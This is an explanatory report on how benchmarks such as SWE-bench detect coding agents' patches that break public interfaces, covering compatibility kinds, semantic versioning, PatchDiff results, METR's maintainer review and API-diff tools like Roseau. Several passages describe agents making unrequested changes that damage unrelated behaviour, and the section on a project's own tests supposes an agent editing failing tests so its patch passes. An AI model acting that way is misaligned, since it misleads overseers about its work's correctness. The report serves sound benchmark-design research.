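# Measuring whether coding agents break existing interfaces: API comparison, semantic versioning and dependent-project tests in benchmarks

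## What an interface is and what it means to break one

A software library is code that one group maintains and other programs use. For example, a program that reads dates from spreadsheets will usually call a date library instead of calculating leap years itself. A project that uses a library is called a dependent project, or client. The library's public interface, or API (application programming interface), consists of the functions, types, parameters and documented behaviour that outside code may use. When maintainers change that interface, dependent projects can stop working, including ones the maintainers have never seen.

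Coding agents now make such changes too. A coding agent is an AI system that edits a code repository (a project's files and their history), runs commands in it and submits a patch, the set of edits for one task. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of automatically graded tasks. The grade depends mainly on whether the patch does what the task required, so an agent can get full marks even if it renamed a parameter that hundreds of other projects use. Library maintainers have long looked for this sort of damage by comparing interfaces before and after a change, following rules about version numbers, and running the tests of dependent projects.

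### Where the interface ends

Much of a library's code is for internal use, so checking whether a patch broke the interface requires knowing what belongs to it. *ROSEAU* (Latappy, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a Java library's API as the subset of its declared symbols (classes, methods, fields and so on) that code outside the library can access. The keywords "public" and "protected" mostly determine which symbols those are.

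Access keywords do not always match what the maintainers intend. Guava, Google's library of Java utilities, has a class named Finalizer that is public for a technical reason, although a comment states that the maintainers consider it internal. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) cites this class as a sign that Java lacks a fine-grained way to separate public interfaces from internal code. Python has no access keywords, only the convention that a leading underscore marks a name as private.

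The behaviour covered by an interface is harder to delimit than the names in it. Darcy, in *Kinds of Compatibility*, a page on the wiki of the OpenJDK project, which develops Java, points out that any observable difference could break some unknown program. Even a new version number could, because a program may refuse to run on versions it does not recognise. Counting every difference as breaking would rule out all change, so a breaking change is usually defined as one that can make correct existing uses of an interface fail or behave differently. For example, Java's documentation for HashSet, a type of unordered collection, warns that the order of the elements may vary, so changing the order is not a breaking change, even if a program that depends on it fails.

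That remedy is only as good as the documentation. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, notes that dependent projects frequently rely on behaviour that nobody intended to offer. When the documentation doesn't cover such behaviour, maintainers and users can disagree in good faith about whether a change broke anything.

Whether a change breaks an interface also depends on which programs count. Darcy distinguishes a change's effect on one particular program, on existing programs, and on any program that could exist. Comparing interfaces helps assess the effect on programs that could exist, while running dependent projects' tests checks a sample of existing ones, so the two methods can easily give different results for the same patch.

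### How a repository change becomes a benchmark task

The best-known benchmarks for coding agents take their tasks from the history of real projects. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, users report bugs and request features in issues. A developer can respond to an issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and merge if they accept it. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned such pairs of issues and pull requests into tasks. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

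They then split each pull request into a test patch, which held the edits to test files, and a reference patch, which held the remaining edits and served as the human solution to the task. For each candidate, they installed the project as it stood before the change, applied the test patch and ran the tests, then applied the reference patch and ran the tests again. They kept the 2,294 tasks for which everything installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing.

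The two runs also separate the tests into two kinds. Target tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it, while regression tests pass in both runs. In one task reprinted in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the issue reports that kernS, a function in the algebra library SymPy, crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The target test calls kernS on that text and checks the result. The agent gets the issue and the old code but never sees the tests. Its patch counts as a solution only if all the target and regression tests pass. SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, uses the same arrangement, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

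Other benchmarks test whether models can repair such damage. For example, *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) gave models projects that no longer compiled after a dependency changed and asked them to fix the projects' own code. This report is instead about whether agents cause the damage.

### Source, binary and behavioural compatibility

Java programmers distinguish three kinds of compatibility because a Java program depends on a library at three stages. First, a compiler translates the program's source code into bytecode and checks every use of the library. Later, possibly on another machine and with a newer copy of the library, the Java virtual machine links the bytecode by finding the library method for each name recorded in it. Then the code runs. In Darcy's definitions, source compatibility concerns the translation, binary compatibility means that programs that linked before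 still link without error, and behavioural compatibility means that the program does the same or an equivalent thing with the same inputs.

Dietrich, Jezek and Brada (2014), in *What Java Developers Know About Compatibility, And Why This Matters*, wrote small programs that pull the three apart. One of them breaks source compatibility:

```java
// library 1.0: the list holds the text "42"
List<String> getList()
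// library 2.0: the list holds the number 42
List<Integer> getList()

// dependent project
List<String> list = Foo.getList();
System.out.println(list.size());
```

The dependent project fails to compile against version 2.0, because a list of numbers is not a list of strings. A copy compiled earlier still runs and prints the same size, because Java discards the element type when it produces bytecode.

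Binary compatibility can fail while the source stays valid:

```java
// library 1.0
public static Collection getColl() { return new ArrayList(); }
// library 2.0
public static List getColl() { return new ArrayList(); }

// dependent project
Collection coll = Foo.getColl();
```

Every List is a Collection, so the dependent project compiles against version 2.0 with no edits. But compiled Java code records each method it calls together with the method's exact return type. The old compiled program refers to a getColl that returns a Collection. The virtual machine can't find that method in version 2.0, so the program stops with a NoSuchMethodError unless it is recompiled.

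For a purely behavioural break, it is enough to change the inside of a method. This version follows an extreme case that Darcy mentions:

```java
// library 1.0
public double foo(double d) { return d * 2.0; }
// library 2.0
public double foo(double d) { throw new IllegalStateException(); }
```

Everything compiles and everything links, and every call fails.

Each of these three changes breaks one kind of compatibility but not the other two, so breaking one kind does not imply breaking another. A single change can also break more than one kind. Removing a method, for example, breaks both source and binary compatibility. The kind of break depends on both the change and the code that uses the interface. In the first case, if the dependent project looped over the list and printed its elements instead of its size, the old compiled copy would still link but would fail at run time when it tried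 to use a number as text.

Even experienced developers often misjudge compatibility. Dietrich and colleagues gave such puzzles to 414 developers, most with at least four years of Java experience, and 62% of the answers were correct. The share was 76% for questions about what happens after recompiling and 51% for questions about what happens to an already compiled program. For the change from Collection to List, it was 27%. A reviewer's impression that a patch "looks compatible" is therefore weak evidence, whether a person or an agent wrote the patch.

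The projects in SWE-bench are written in Python, where the distinction between source and binary compatibility mostly disappears. Python normally doesn't check calls against the library before the program runs, so a missing function or parameter causes an error only when the program reaches the line that uses it. Chen and colleagues therefore use a distinction that fits more languages, between syntactic breaks, which change names, signatures or visibility, and behavioural breaks, which change what the code does without changing any of those.

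Behavioural breaking changes are harder to find than other kinds and, in at least one large sample, more common. Chen and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues counted 1,519 breaking changes in npm, the JavaScript package collection, and that 1,034 of them (68.1%) were behavioural. In a separate set of 296 behavioural breaks in Java libraries, 162 changed what a method returned and 105 changed which errors it raised.

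A behavioural break need not be a mistake. Scikit-Learn, a Python library for machine learning, changed the default value of the gamma parameter in one of its classifiers. In Chen and colleagues' example, the change raised accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82. Few users would object to that, but the same code would no longer reproduce results published with the old default.

### Breaking users by adding something

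Removing or renaming part of an interface can break its users' code, and so can adding to it. The standard example of a breaking addition comes from JavaServlet, the library that defines how Java web servers pass requests to programs. *SERVLET_SPEC-13* (Chan, 2012), a message to the specification's mailing list, gave the documentation for a new method, changeSessionId(), which gives a visitor's session a new identifier. The method was meant to protect against session fixation, in which an attacker tricks a visitor into using a session identifier the attacker already knows. Version 3.1.0 of the library, released in April 2013, added the method to HttpServletRequest.

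HttpServletRequest is an "interface" in a narrower, Java-specific sense, a list of methods for other classes to define. JavaServlet 3.1.0 added the method changeSessionId() to this list. Projects that only call the interface's methods were unaffected, but Spring, a framework for building Java applications, also defines them in MockHttpServletRequest, a stand-in for a real request that developers use in tests. Java requires such a class to define every method on the list, so the mock class doesn't compile against JavaServlet 3.1.0 until someone writes changeSessionId() for it. Ochoa and colleagues use this case to explain breaking changes, but they wrongly cite Spring 4.2.5. Spring's own list of API differences shows that the mock class gained the method in 4.0.3, so the example applies only to earlier versions.

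Here too, a change can preserve one kind of compatibility and break another. Darcy explains that when a method is added to any interface, a class compiled against the old version still links with the new one and fails only if a program calls the missing method.

Adding a method to an internal class can also break a dependent project. Latappy and colleagues describe a library in which a public class B extends an internal class A, and a dependent project extends B. When the maintainers add a method to A that every concrete subclass must define, the dependent project no longer compiles, even though its code never refers to A.

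Additions can break callers too. Suppose a library has a method foo that accepts a decimal number and doubles it, and the maintainers add a second foo for large whole numbers. Once callers recompile, their calls with whole numbers silently go to the new method. In Darcy's example, the new method doubles the number before converting it to a decimal, so a large positive input can overflow and produce a negative result.

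### Version numbers

Maintainers use version numbers to warn users about breaking changes. Preston-Werner's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* sets out a common format, major.minor.patch. Maintainers raise the major number for incompatible changes to the public interface, the minor number for additions that leave existing uses working, and the patch number for compatible bug fixes. (Here "patch" means a position in the number, not a set of edits.) From version 2.4.1, a bug fix leads to 2.4.2, a new function to 2.5.0 and a removed function to 3.0.0. A project must declare its public interface, in the code or in documentation, because otherwise nobody could tell which changes are incompatible. While a library is at major version zero (0.y.z), anything may change at any time. Under these rules, the new method in HttpServletRequest required version 4.0.0, at least if people who implement the interface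 count as its users.

### An invented example: the date library

Suppose that a Python date library, at version 2.4.1, offers a function parse that turns text into a date. The library and everything that happens to it here are invented. A user opens an issue: dates in week notation come out a week early, so that "2021-W01-1", the Monday of the first week of 2021, gives 28 December 2020 instead of 4 January 2021. A coding agent gets the issue, finds the faulty arithmetic and corrects it. While it is in the function it also tidies up:

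```python
# before the patch
def parse(text, tz=None):
    """Return the date in text. Raise ValueError on bad input."""

# after the patch
def parse(text, timezone=None):
    """Return the date in text, or None on bad input."""
```

The target test parses "2021-W01-1", gets 4 January and passes. Meanwhile, two dependent projects contain these lines:

```python
# project one
when = parse(field, tz="UTC")

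# project two
try:
    when = parse(field)
except ValueError:
    rejected.append(field)
```

Project one now stops with a TypeError because parse no longer has a parameter named tz. A project that passed the time zone by position, as in parse(field, "UTC"), would still work. Project two keeps running, but its handler for bad input no longer runs, and every malformed date enters the project's data as None.

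Both edits are collateral breaks, meaning breaking changes that the task neither asked for nor needed. The rename is easier to deal with because it produces an error at the line that needs correcting. The None edit is a behavioural break. It may cause a crash much later in an unrelated part of project two, or it may just leave dates missing from a table without causing a crash.

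## How coding-agent benchmarks check for regressions today

SWE-bench requires a patch to pass regression tests as well as the target tests, but it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch can therefore pass and still break behaviour that other test files cover, or that no test covers.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Grading starts from a container, an isolated environment that holds the project's old code with its dependencies installed. In the current grading code, which SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents, the process then has four steps:

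1. The grading program applies the agent's patch. If the patch doesn't fit the code, the task counts as unsolved.
2. It applies the test patch, which brings in the test files from the original pull request.
3. It runs the selected test files and records the result of each test.
4. It looks up the task's target tests and regression tests in those results.

Jimenez and colleagues originally applied the test patch before the agent's patch, but the other steps were much the same.

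A patch that fixes the issue completely but breaks one listed regression test gets the same grade as a patch that does nothing. The headline score is the percentage of tasks resolved, so it doesn't show how many patches failed because of regressions. But the grading program saves each task's failed regression tests in a separate list, so anyone with those lists can count them.

A listed test that is missing from the results normally counts as failed, so a patch can't pass by making a test disappear. A skipped regression test doesn't count as a break, although a skipped target test counts as a failure. For six JavaScript projects, however, a test counts as broken only if the output explicitly lists it as failed. A task with no regression tests passes that part of the grading automatically.

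SWE-bench also ignores tests that passed before the reference patch and failed after it. This makes sense because the original developers may have changed the behaviour on purpose, and an agent that makes the same change shouldn't be penalised for it.

### Which tests SWE-bench runs

For each task, Jimenez and colleagues built a test command that runs all the tests in the test patch's files and no others. These include old tests unrelated to the issue, which serve as the regression tests. The median task has 51 tests of existing behaviour. The average per task is about 33 for the web framework Flask and 242 for the plotting library matplotlib.

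SWE-bench's documentation summarises this step as "Run the repository's test suite", which could suggest that all the project's tests run. OpenAI gave a more precise description to the software developers it hired to check the tasks. Its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* state that the test files from the original pull request would be applied to the engineer's code and run.

The selected files are a reasonable place to look for regressions, since developers usually put the test for a fix near other tests of the same feature. But many parts of a project can call the same function, and the tests for those parts may be in files the pull request didn't touch.

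### Whether newer benchmarks run more

SWE-bench is still used, mostly through SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI's annotators judged to be clear and fairly tested. For example, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) reports results on 50 tasks from Verified and 60 from SWE-Bench Pro.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They took pairs of consecutive versions of a project and separated the changes to test files from the rest, much as SWE-bench does. Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark's results, says the regression tests confirm that unrelated functionality still works.

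EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, grades a patch by applying it, running a task-specific script and checking that all the listed target and regression tests pass. Tests on neither list don't affect the grade, even if the script runs them. Deng and colleagues don't specify whether the lists draw on the project's whole test suite or only on the changed files, so it's unclear whether Pro fixes the gap in SWE-bench.

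Pro's human review could even have removed useful regression tests. The reviewers dropped tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task description. Deng and colleagues say in one place that the review covered the target tests and in another that it covered all tests. Dropping irrelevant target tests is sensible, because an agent can't be expected to meet a requirement it wasn't given. But tests that catch collateral breaks often look irrelevant to the task, so the same rule would do harm if the reviewers applied it to regression tests.

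Pro also gives the agent a description of the interface when a task involves creating or changing public functions or classes. The description lists the names and signatures that the tests use, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because it uses a different name. It doesn't identify which existing names the agent has to preserve.

Many other benchmarks follow SWE-bench's design. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveyed 242 papers and found that 76.4% of them report the percentage of tasks resolved. Newer benchmarks cover more programming languages, issues with images, and recent issues that models are less likely to have seen in training. These changes don't require running more of a project's existing tests. Some researchers work on the tests themselves. SWE-ABS, for example, strengthens test suites to expose wrong patches that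 currently pass. SWE-Mutation assesses how reliable the suites are through mutation analysis, which plants small faults in code and checks whether the tests fail. Other benchmarks give agents a sequence of changes to make to the same project, where early damage can cause problems later.

Accurate grading matters more as scores rise. The best model Deng and colleagues tested resolved 43.6% of Pro's public tasks in 2025, while Jiang and colleagues report 80.3% for systems using Claude Fable 5. At that level, wrongly accepting a few percent of patches can change which system ranks first.

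### What happens when all the tests run

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how many patches pass SWE-bench's selected tests but fail other tests in the same project. They used patches that the systems CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands had produced for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark counted 877 of these patches as correct.

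Wang and colleagues ran all the project's available test files with each agent's patch and again with the reference patch. They looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. To exclude flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, they ran those tests 20 more times with the reference patch. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as one that rejects spaces at the end of a line.

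Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. If these patches counted as failures, the systems' scores would drop as follows:

| System | Patches accepted by SWE-bench | Failed when all tests ran | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |

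One of the 68 patches was for Django, a framework for building websites. The issue was a request for Django to encode session data, the information a site keeps about a visitor between requests, in an older format when a particular setting was on. CodeStory's patch did this, but the existing function for decoding the older format couldn't handle the result. The patch passed the selected tests. It failed a test of the decoding function, but SWE-bench didn't run the file containing that test.

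Wang and colleagues recommend running all developer tests by default, except those that don't concern functionality. This improvement takes fairly little effort, since the tests already exist. The main extra work is finding the flaky tests and the tests of coding conventions, because otherwise a benchmark would fail patches for reasons unrelated to regressions.

### Looking for differences with generated tests

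Passing all the developers' tests doesn't prove that a patch is correct, so Wang and colleagues also built PatchDiff, which looks for differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the reference patch. It uses a language model to write differentiating tests, which pass with one patch and fail with the other.

PatchDiff first selects which functions to test. It runs the project's tests and records the chain of calls from each test to a function that either patch modified. The first function in the chain that isn't part of the test code becomes a candidate. For example, if a test calls `parse`, which calls a modified function `read_week`, the candidate is `parse`. Developers usually have specific expectations of the functions they test directly, so a difference in how those functions behave is more likely to matter. To save money, PatchDiff picks at most ten candidates, preferring those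 with the shortest chains to the modified code.

PatchDiff then gives the model, GPT-4o mini, both patches, the relevant code and examples of how existing tests call the function. The model must reason about how the patches differ and write a test that distinguishes them. PatchDiff asks for ten attempts per function. When tests fail with both patches, the model gets up to two rounds to repair them to pass with the reference patch. Finally, PatchDiff runs each successful test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

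An issue in SymPy, the algebra library, shows what such a test can find. SymPy's `Point2D` creates a point from two coordinates and raises a ValueError if either is imaginary. SymPy also has a setting, `evaluate=False`, that leaves expressions unevaluated. A user reported that with this setting, even the point (1, 2) raised this error. The function `im`, which extracts the imaginary part of a number, was returning an unevaluated expression, which Python treated as true even when its value was zero.

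In simplified form, the original code and the two patches look like this:

```python
# original code
if any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("Imaginary coordinates are not permitted.")

# CodeStory's patch
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("Imaginary coordinates are not permitted.")

# reference patch
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("Imaginary coordinates are not permitted.")
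```

The reference patch correctly checks whether the imaginary part is zero, while CodeStory's patch skips the whole check when `evaluate` is false. Both patches accept (1, 2), so both pass SWE-bench's tests. PatchDiff's test calls `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. This call raises a ValueError with the reference patch, but with CodeStory's patch SymPy creates the invalid point without an error.

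This is both a behavioural and a collateral break, because the user wanted ordinary points to work and never asked for SymPy to accept imaginary ones.

PatchDiff found differences for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those 260 had passed the developers' full test suites.

Wang and colleagues also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, which aim to cover as much code as possible. On 133 patches that all three tools could in principle handle, PatchDiff found differences for 56 and the other two found none. This is weak evidence about the value of aiming for coverage, because the other two mostly failed to produce any tests. Pynguin produced them for 3 patches and CoverUp for 40.

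### How many of the differences are errors

Two patches can behave differently and both be acceptable, so Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand, comparing each with the issue, the tests and the reference patch. They judged 22 to be incorrect and 4 to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

The 22 incorrect patches went wrong in several ways:

| Problem | Patches |
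|---|---:|
| Fixed the issue but damaged unrelated functionality | 11 |
| Fixed only part of the issue | 6 |
| Fixed the issue but also made an unnecessary, harmful change | 3 |
| Contained a plain coding error | 2 |

The 11 patches in the first row and the 3 in the third are the closest to collateral breaks. The `Point2D` patch is in the first row. One patch in the third row, by LearnByInteract for Django, made the right fix but also repeated a nearby line, which put duplicate items into a list.

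Half of the 22 incorrect patches had passed every developer test. Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the reference patch because the agent made an extra change, and only 4 because it left one out. Most of the others made the same change in a different way. Extra changes caused 8 of the 22 errors.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that about 11% of the 877 accepted patches are incorrect. Applying the sample's rate of 22 wrong patches in 77 to all 260 differing patches gives about 74. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff finding a difference, which brings the total to about 97. They calculate that accepting these incorrect patches inflated the systems' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average, although their abstract gives 6.2.

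The 11% counts all the undecided patches as acceptable. If they were all incorrect, the figure would be about 31%. The undecided patches are hard to judge because the issue often doesn't specify the behaviour in question. For example, one matplotlib issue reported an error when saving a figure to a file. The agent's patch fixed the error, but a reloaded figure no longer had access to its canvas, the object it is drawn on, whereas it did with the reference patch. The issue doesn't specify whether the canvas should be available. Any check that compares behaviour faces the problem of judging such differences.

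PatchDiff only tests functions that the developers' tests call directly, so it would miss a break in a public function that no test calls. It also needs a reference patch, which exists for benchmark tasks but not for new work. The three systems studied with it resolved at most 62.2% of the tasks, so the error rates of current agents could be quite different.

### What maintainers noticed

Project maintainers can also judge whether accepted patches are good enough. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review in which four maintainers assessed 296 agent patches. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

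METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, and didn't tell them which patches came from agents. It mixed in 47 reference patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. An agent with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the scores from SWE-bench's automated grader, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

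Most of this gap may have little to do with regressions. Maintainers could give three reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't correctly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was too low. METR charts how often each reason occurred but doesn't give the percentages in the text. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, concluded from the results that maintainers rarely rejected patches for breaking other code. He took this as a sign that patches that pass the grader generally work for the project, and suggested that the remaining rejections could point to insufficient tests.

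Ritter's reading is plausible, but it doesn't show that collateral breaks are rare. The maintainers had no continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests on each proposed change, because it no longer worked on the old versions of the projects that METR used. They had to find breakages by reading the code, and the Java puzzles in the previous section showed that even experienced developers often misjudge compatibility that way. METR also told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, which could have made them less inclined to look for breakages.

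The categories probably also hide some breaks. METR's chart counts only the main reason for each rejection, so a patch that failed to solve the issue and also broke something else could be counted only as failing to solve the issue. METR defined "breaks other code" as touching unrelated code and causing breakages. The renamed parameter in the date library is in the same function as the bug, so a maintainer who noticed it might well have chosen a different reason.

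METR's description of this category refers to other code in the same repository, although LeadDev's article describes it as breaking "other users' code". The review therefore provides very little evidence about dependent projects. Agents also got only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and the newest model in the review is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### What a project's own tests leave out

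Running every test in the repository would have caught the 68 patches that Wang and colleagues found, and a benchmark could do this without new tests. But a project's tests cover only what its maintainers thought to check, and outside users may call the library in ways those tests don't.

The two collateral breaks in the date library show the difference. Suppose that the original pull request added its target test to a file about week notation, and that the library's tests include the following:

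```python
# tests/test_weeks.py: changed by the original pull request
def test_first_week():      # target test
    assert parse("2021-W01-1") == date(2021, 1, 4)

def test_plain_date():      # regression test
    assert parse("2021-01-04") == date(2021, 1, 4)

# tests/test_errors.py: not changed
def test_bad_input():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        parse("not a date")
```

SWE-bench would run only the first file, where both tests pass, so the agent would get full marks. Running all the tests would include `test_bad_input`, which passes only if `parse` raises a ValueError. The agent's version returns None, so that test would fail and the benchmark would catch the break that would have put missing dates into project two's data.

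The renamed parameter is harder to catch. Suppose the library's time-zone tests all pass the zone by position, as in `parse("2021-01-04", "UTC")`. These calls still work after the rename, so the whole test suite passes, but project one crashes because it passes the zone by name. The maintainers could have written a test that uses the name, but they had no particular reason to and may not know that project one exists.

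Even a test that uses `tz=` might not catch the rename, because a coding agent can run the project's tests while it works, see that this one now fails, and change it to use `timezone=`. It could also change `test_bad_input` to expect None. A benchmark that runs the whole suite would therefore need to restore the original test files before grading. Restoring them doesn't help if no original test uses `tz=`. To catch the rename in that case, the benchmark would have to compare the parameter names before and after the patch, or run code from a project that uses `tz=`.

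## Comparing the public interface before and after a change

Interface comparison extracts a library's public interface before and after a change and lists the differences. It requires neither tests nor a list of dependent projects. In the date library, it would reveal the renamed `tz` parameter, which the library's own tests missed.

### From source code to a list of breaks

Comparison tools exist for many languages, and most of them work in much the same way:

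1. Extract all the symbols from the old and new versions of the library.
2. Keep the exported symbols, meaning those that outside code can access.
3. Match each exported symbol in the old version with its counterpart in the new one.
4. Apply a set of rules to each matching pair and to the symbols left over.
5. Report the differences that the rules class as breaking.

Roseau, a Java tool by Latappy and colleagues, follows these steps closely. A library's API consists of the declared symbols that are exported. In Java, a symbol is exported if it and everything that contains it are public or protected. For a protected member, outside code must also be able to extend its class, because that code accesses the member through a subclass.

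Roseau matches classes and fields by full name, and methods by full name and parameter types. An old symbol with no match is a removal, which always counts as a break. A new symbol with no match is an addition, which counts as compatible unless it is an abstract method, which subclasses must define. A renamed method therefore appears as a removal and an addition.

When two symbols match, Roseau checks the pair against more than 30 rules. For example, `getColl()` from the compatibility puzzles matches because it has the same name and no parameters in both versions. Roseau then applies a rule on return types and reports the change from Collection to List. Other rules cover methods that become static and classes that become final, which outside code can no longer extend.

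Roseau has to derive some of these properties because the code doesn't state them. For example, a class is effectively final if subclasses can't call any of its constructors, even without the keyword "final". An agent that makes a class's only constructor private therefore breaks every outside subclass, and Roseau reports this as the class becoming final.

Inherited methods need similar care. This is the library mentioned earlier in which a change to an internal class breaks a dependent project:

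```java
// library
abstract class A {                    // internal
    protected abstract void n();      // added by the patch
}
public abstract class B extends A {
    protected abstract void m();
}

// dependent project
class C extends B {
    protected void m() { }            // no n(), so C doesn't compile
}
```

Roseau collects all the methods of B, including those it inherits. The old B has m, and the new B has m and n. Since n is abstract and has no match in the old version, Roseau reports a break in B. A tool that checked only the methods written inside exported classes would miss n, because it was added to class A, which isn't exported. The rule for new abstract methods also covers `changeSessionId()`, which JavaServlet added to HttpServletRequest.

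Access keywords don't fully determine which symbols belong to the public interface, so users of Roseau can exclude packages with names such as "internal" and symbols with labels they choose. Google's Guava library, for example, labelled a large part of its interface @Beta to warn that it could change, then removed nearly all those labels in version 32.0. Before that version, the number of breaks counted in a patch to Guava could depend heavily on whether the comparison included beta features.

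### How accurate the Java tools are

Latappy and colleagues compared Roseau with japicmp and Revapi, two older tools that Java projects still use. They extended an existing benchmark built from two versions of an artificial library. Each of its 267 cases changes one symbol and includes a small program that uses it. To determine whether each change was breaking, they recompiled the program against the new version and also linked the old compiled program with it. They counted 181 changes as breaking and 86 as compatible.

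Some of the original programs were too weak to reveal a break. In one case, a generic type `Lib<A>` changed to accept only numbers as A. The test program used `Lib<Integer>`, which still compiled, so the benchmark wrongly treated the change as compatible. A program that used `Lib<String>` would have failed. Latappy and colleagues reviewed all the programs by hand and strengthened those with this problem. The tools then scored as follows:

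| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| japicmp | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Revapi | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Roseau | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real breaks that it reports. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. For japicmp, F1 is 2 × 0.90 × 0.82 / (0.90 + 0.82) = 0.86. Of the 181 breaks, japicmp missed about 33, Revapi about 5 and Roseau about 2.

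These scores count a report as correct even if the tool confuses source and binary compatibility. When the tools also had to distinguish the two, Roseau's F1 was 0.94 for each. Accuracy can also change a lot between versions of a tool. The review by Chen and colleagues lists detection rates of 66% for japicmp and 82% for Revapi from an older evaluation. At the time, japicmp couldn't detect breaks that involved generic types, but its developers have since added that ability.

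Roseau's developers ran the evaluation in which it leads, and they revised the test cases themselves. The artificial cases also aren't representative of real patches, because they cover each kind of change systematically, however rare, and two thirds of them are breaking. Roseau's precision of 0.98 corresponds to about 4 false alarms on the 86 compatible cases. If only one interface change in ten were breaking, the same error rates would lower its precision to roughly 0.7. Real patches also contain many changes that don't affect the interface and wouldn't trigger any rule, so the benchmark can't predict how often a tool would wrongly flag an agent's patch as breaking.

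### Comparing versions without building them

japicmp and Revapi accept only JAR files, the compiled packages in which Java libraries reach their users. Using either tool on a patch therefore means building the library once without the patch and once with it. Earlier studies found that only about half of the Java projects on GitHub build automatically. Benchmark tasks are a favourable case, because their creators have already found a way to build and test the project, but each build still takes time.

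Roseau can read source code directly. It skips method bodies, because the interface depends only on the methods' declarations. Latappy and colleagues tested it on 60 popular libraries, comparing each with an identical copy of itself, which forces the tool to check the whole interface. Roseau analysed each library in under two seconds.

The difference is much larger over a project's history. Guava's main branch had 6,839 commits (saved changes) spanning 14 years. In a sample of 100 commits, building a JAR file took 69 seconds on average, so building one for every commit would take about five and a half days. Roseau analysed the entire history in 13 minutes, partly because it processes only the files that each commit changed.

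The number of reported breaks is a poor measure of damage. One Guava commit from 2016 accounted for 270 breaks because it removed 270 overloads (methods with the same name but different parameter types) from a single class. The maintainers had added them to avoid some number conversions. Reversing that one decision counted as 270 breaks, whereas removing one heavily used method would count as only one.

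Maintainers usually compare their current code with the latest release, since that is what most users have. To find out what an agent broke, a benchmark has to compare the patched code with the code immediately before the patch, or the results would also include earlier changes by other people. But the pre-patch code can contain unreleased functions, and removing one would count as a break even though few people, if any, could have used it.

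### How cargo-semver-checks applies rules to Rust

The tool cargo-semver-checks compares two versions of a Rust package, called a crate, and reports changes that break semantic versioning. It runs rustdoc, Rust's documentation generator, on both versions to produce machine-readable files that list each version's types and functions and their properties.

Each rule, or lint, is a query over the two files. One lint, for example, finds public functions that are in the old file but not the new one. The queries don't depend on the files' exact format, which makes the tool much easier to maintain. According to *cargo-semver-checks 2025 Year in Review*, published in January 2026, rustdoc's format went through 26 versions in 2025 without users having to do anything.

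Working from rustdoc's output helps with breaks that are far from the edited line. Consider this code:

```rust
struct Foo { x: String }      // the patch changes String to Rc<str>
pub struct Bar { y: Foo }
```

`Foo` and its field `x` are internal, but changing `x` from a `String` to an `Rc<str>` also affects the public type `Bar`. The Rust compiler automatically determines whether programs can safely share a type between threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Unlike a `String`, an `Rc<str>` is not safe to share, so the edit makes `Bar` unsafe to share too. Programs that send a `Bar` to another thread no longer compile. Rustdoc lists this property for each public type, so a query can detect when a type loses it.

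Rust also has a strict rule about enumerations, types whose values come from a fixed list of variants. Nowak and Gruevski (2023), in *Semver violations are common, better tooling is the answer*, give this example:

```rust
// library: the patch adds Third
pub enum Example { First, Second, Third }

// dependent project
fn witness(value: Example) {
    match value {
        Example::First => {}
        Example::Second => {}
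    }
}
```

The function compiles with the old library but not with the new one, because Rust requires a `match` to cover every variant. Nowak and Gruevski call such a program a witness, because it proves that code outside the library can break. Maintainers can avoid this kind of break by marking the enumeration as non-exhaustive in advance, so that users have to include a fallback for unknown variants.

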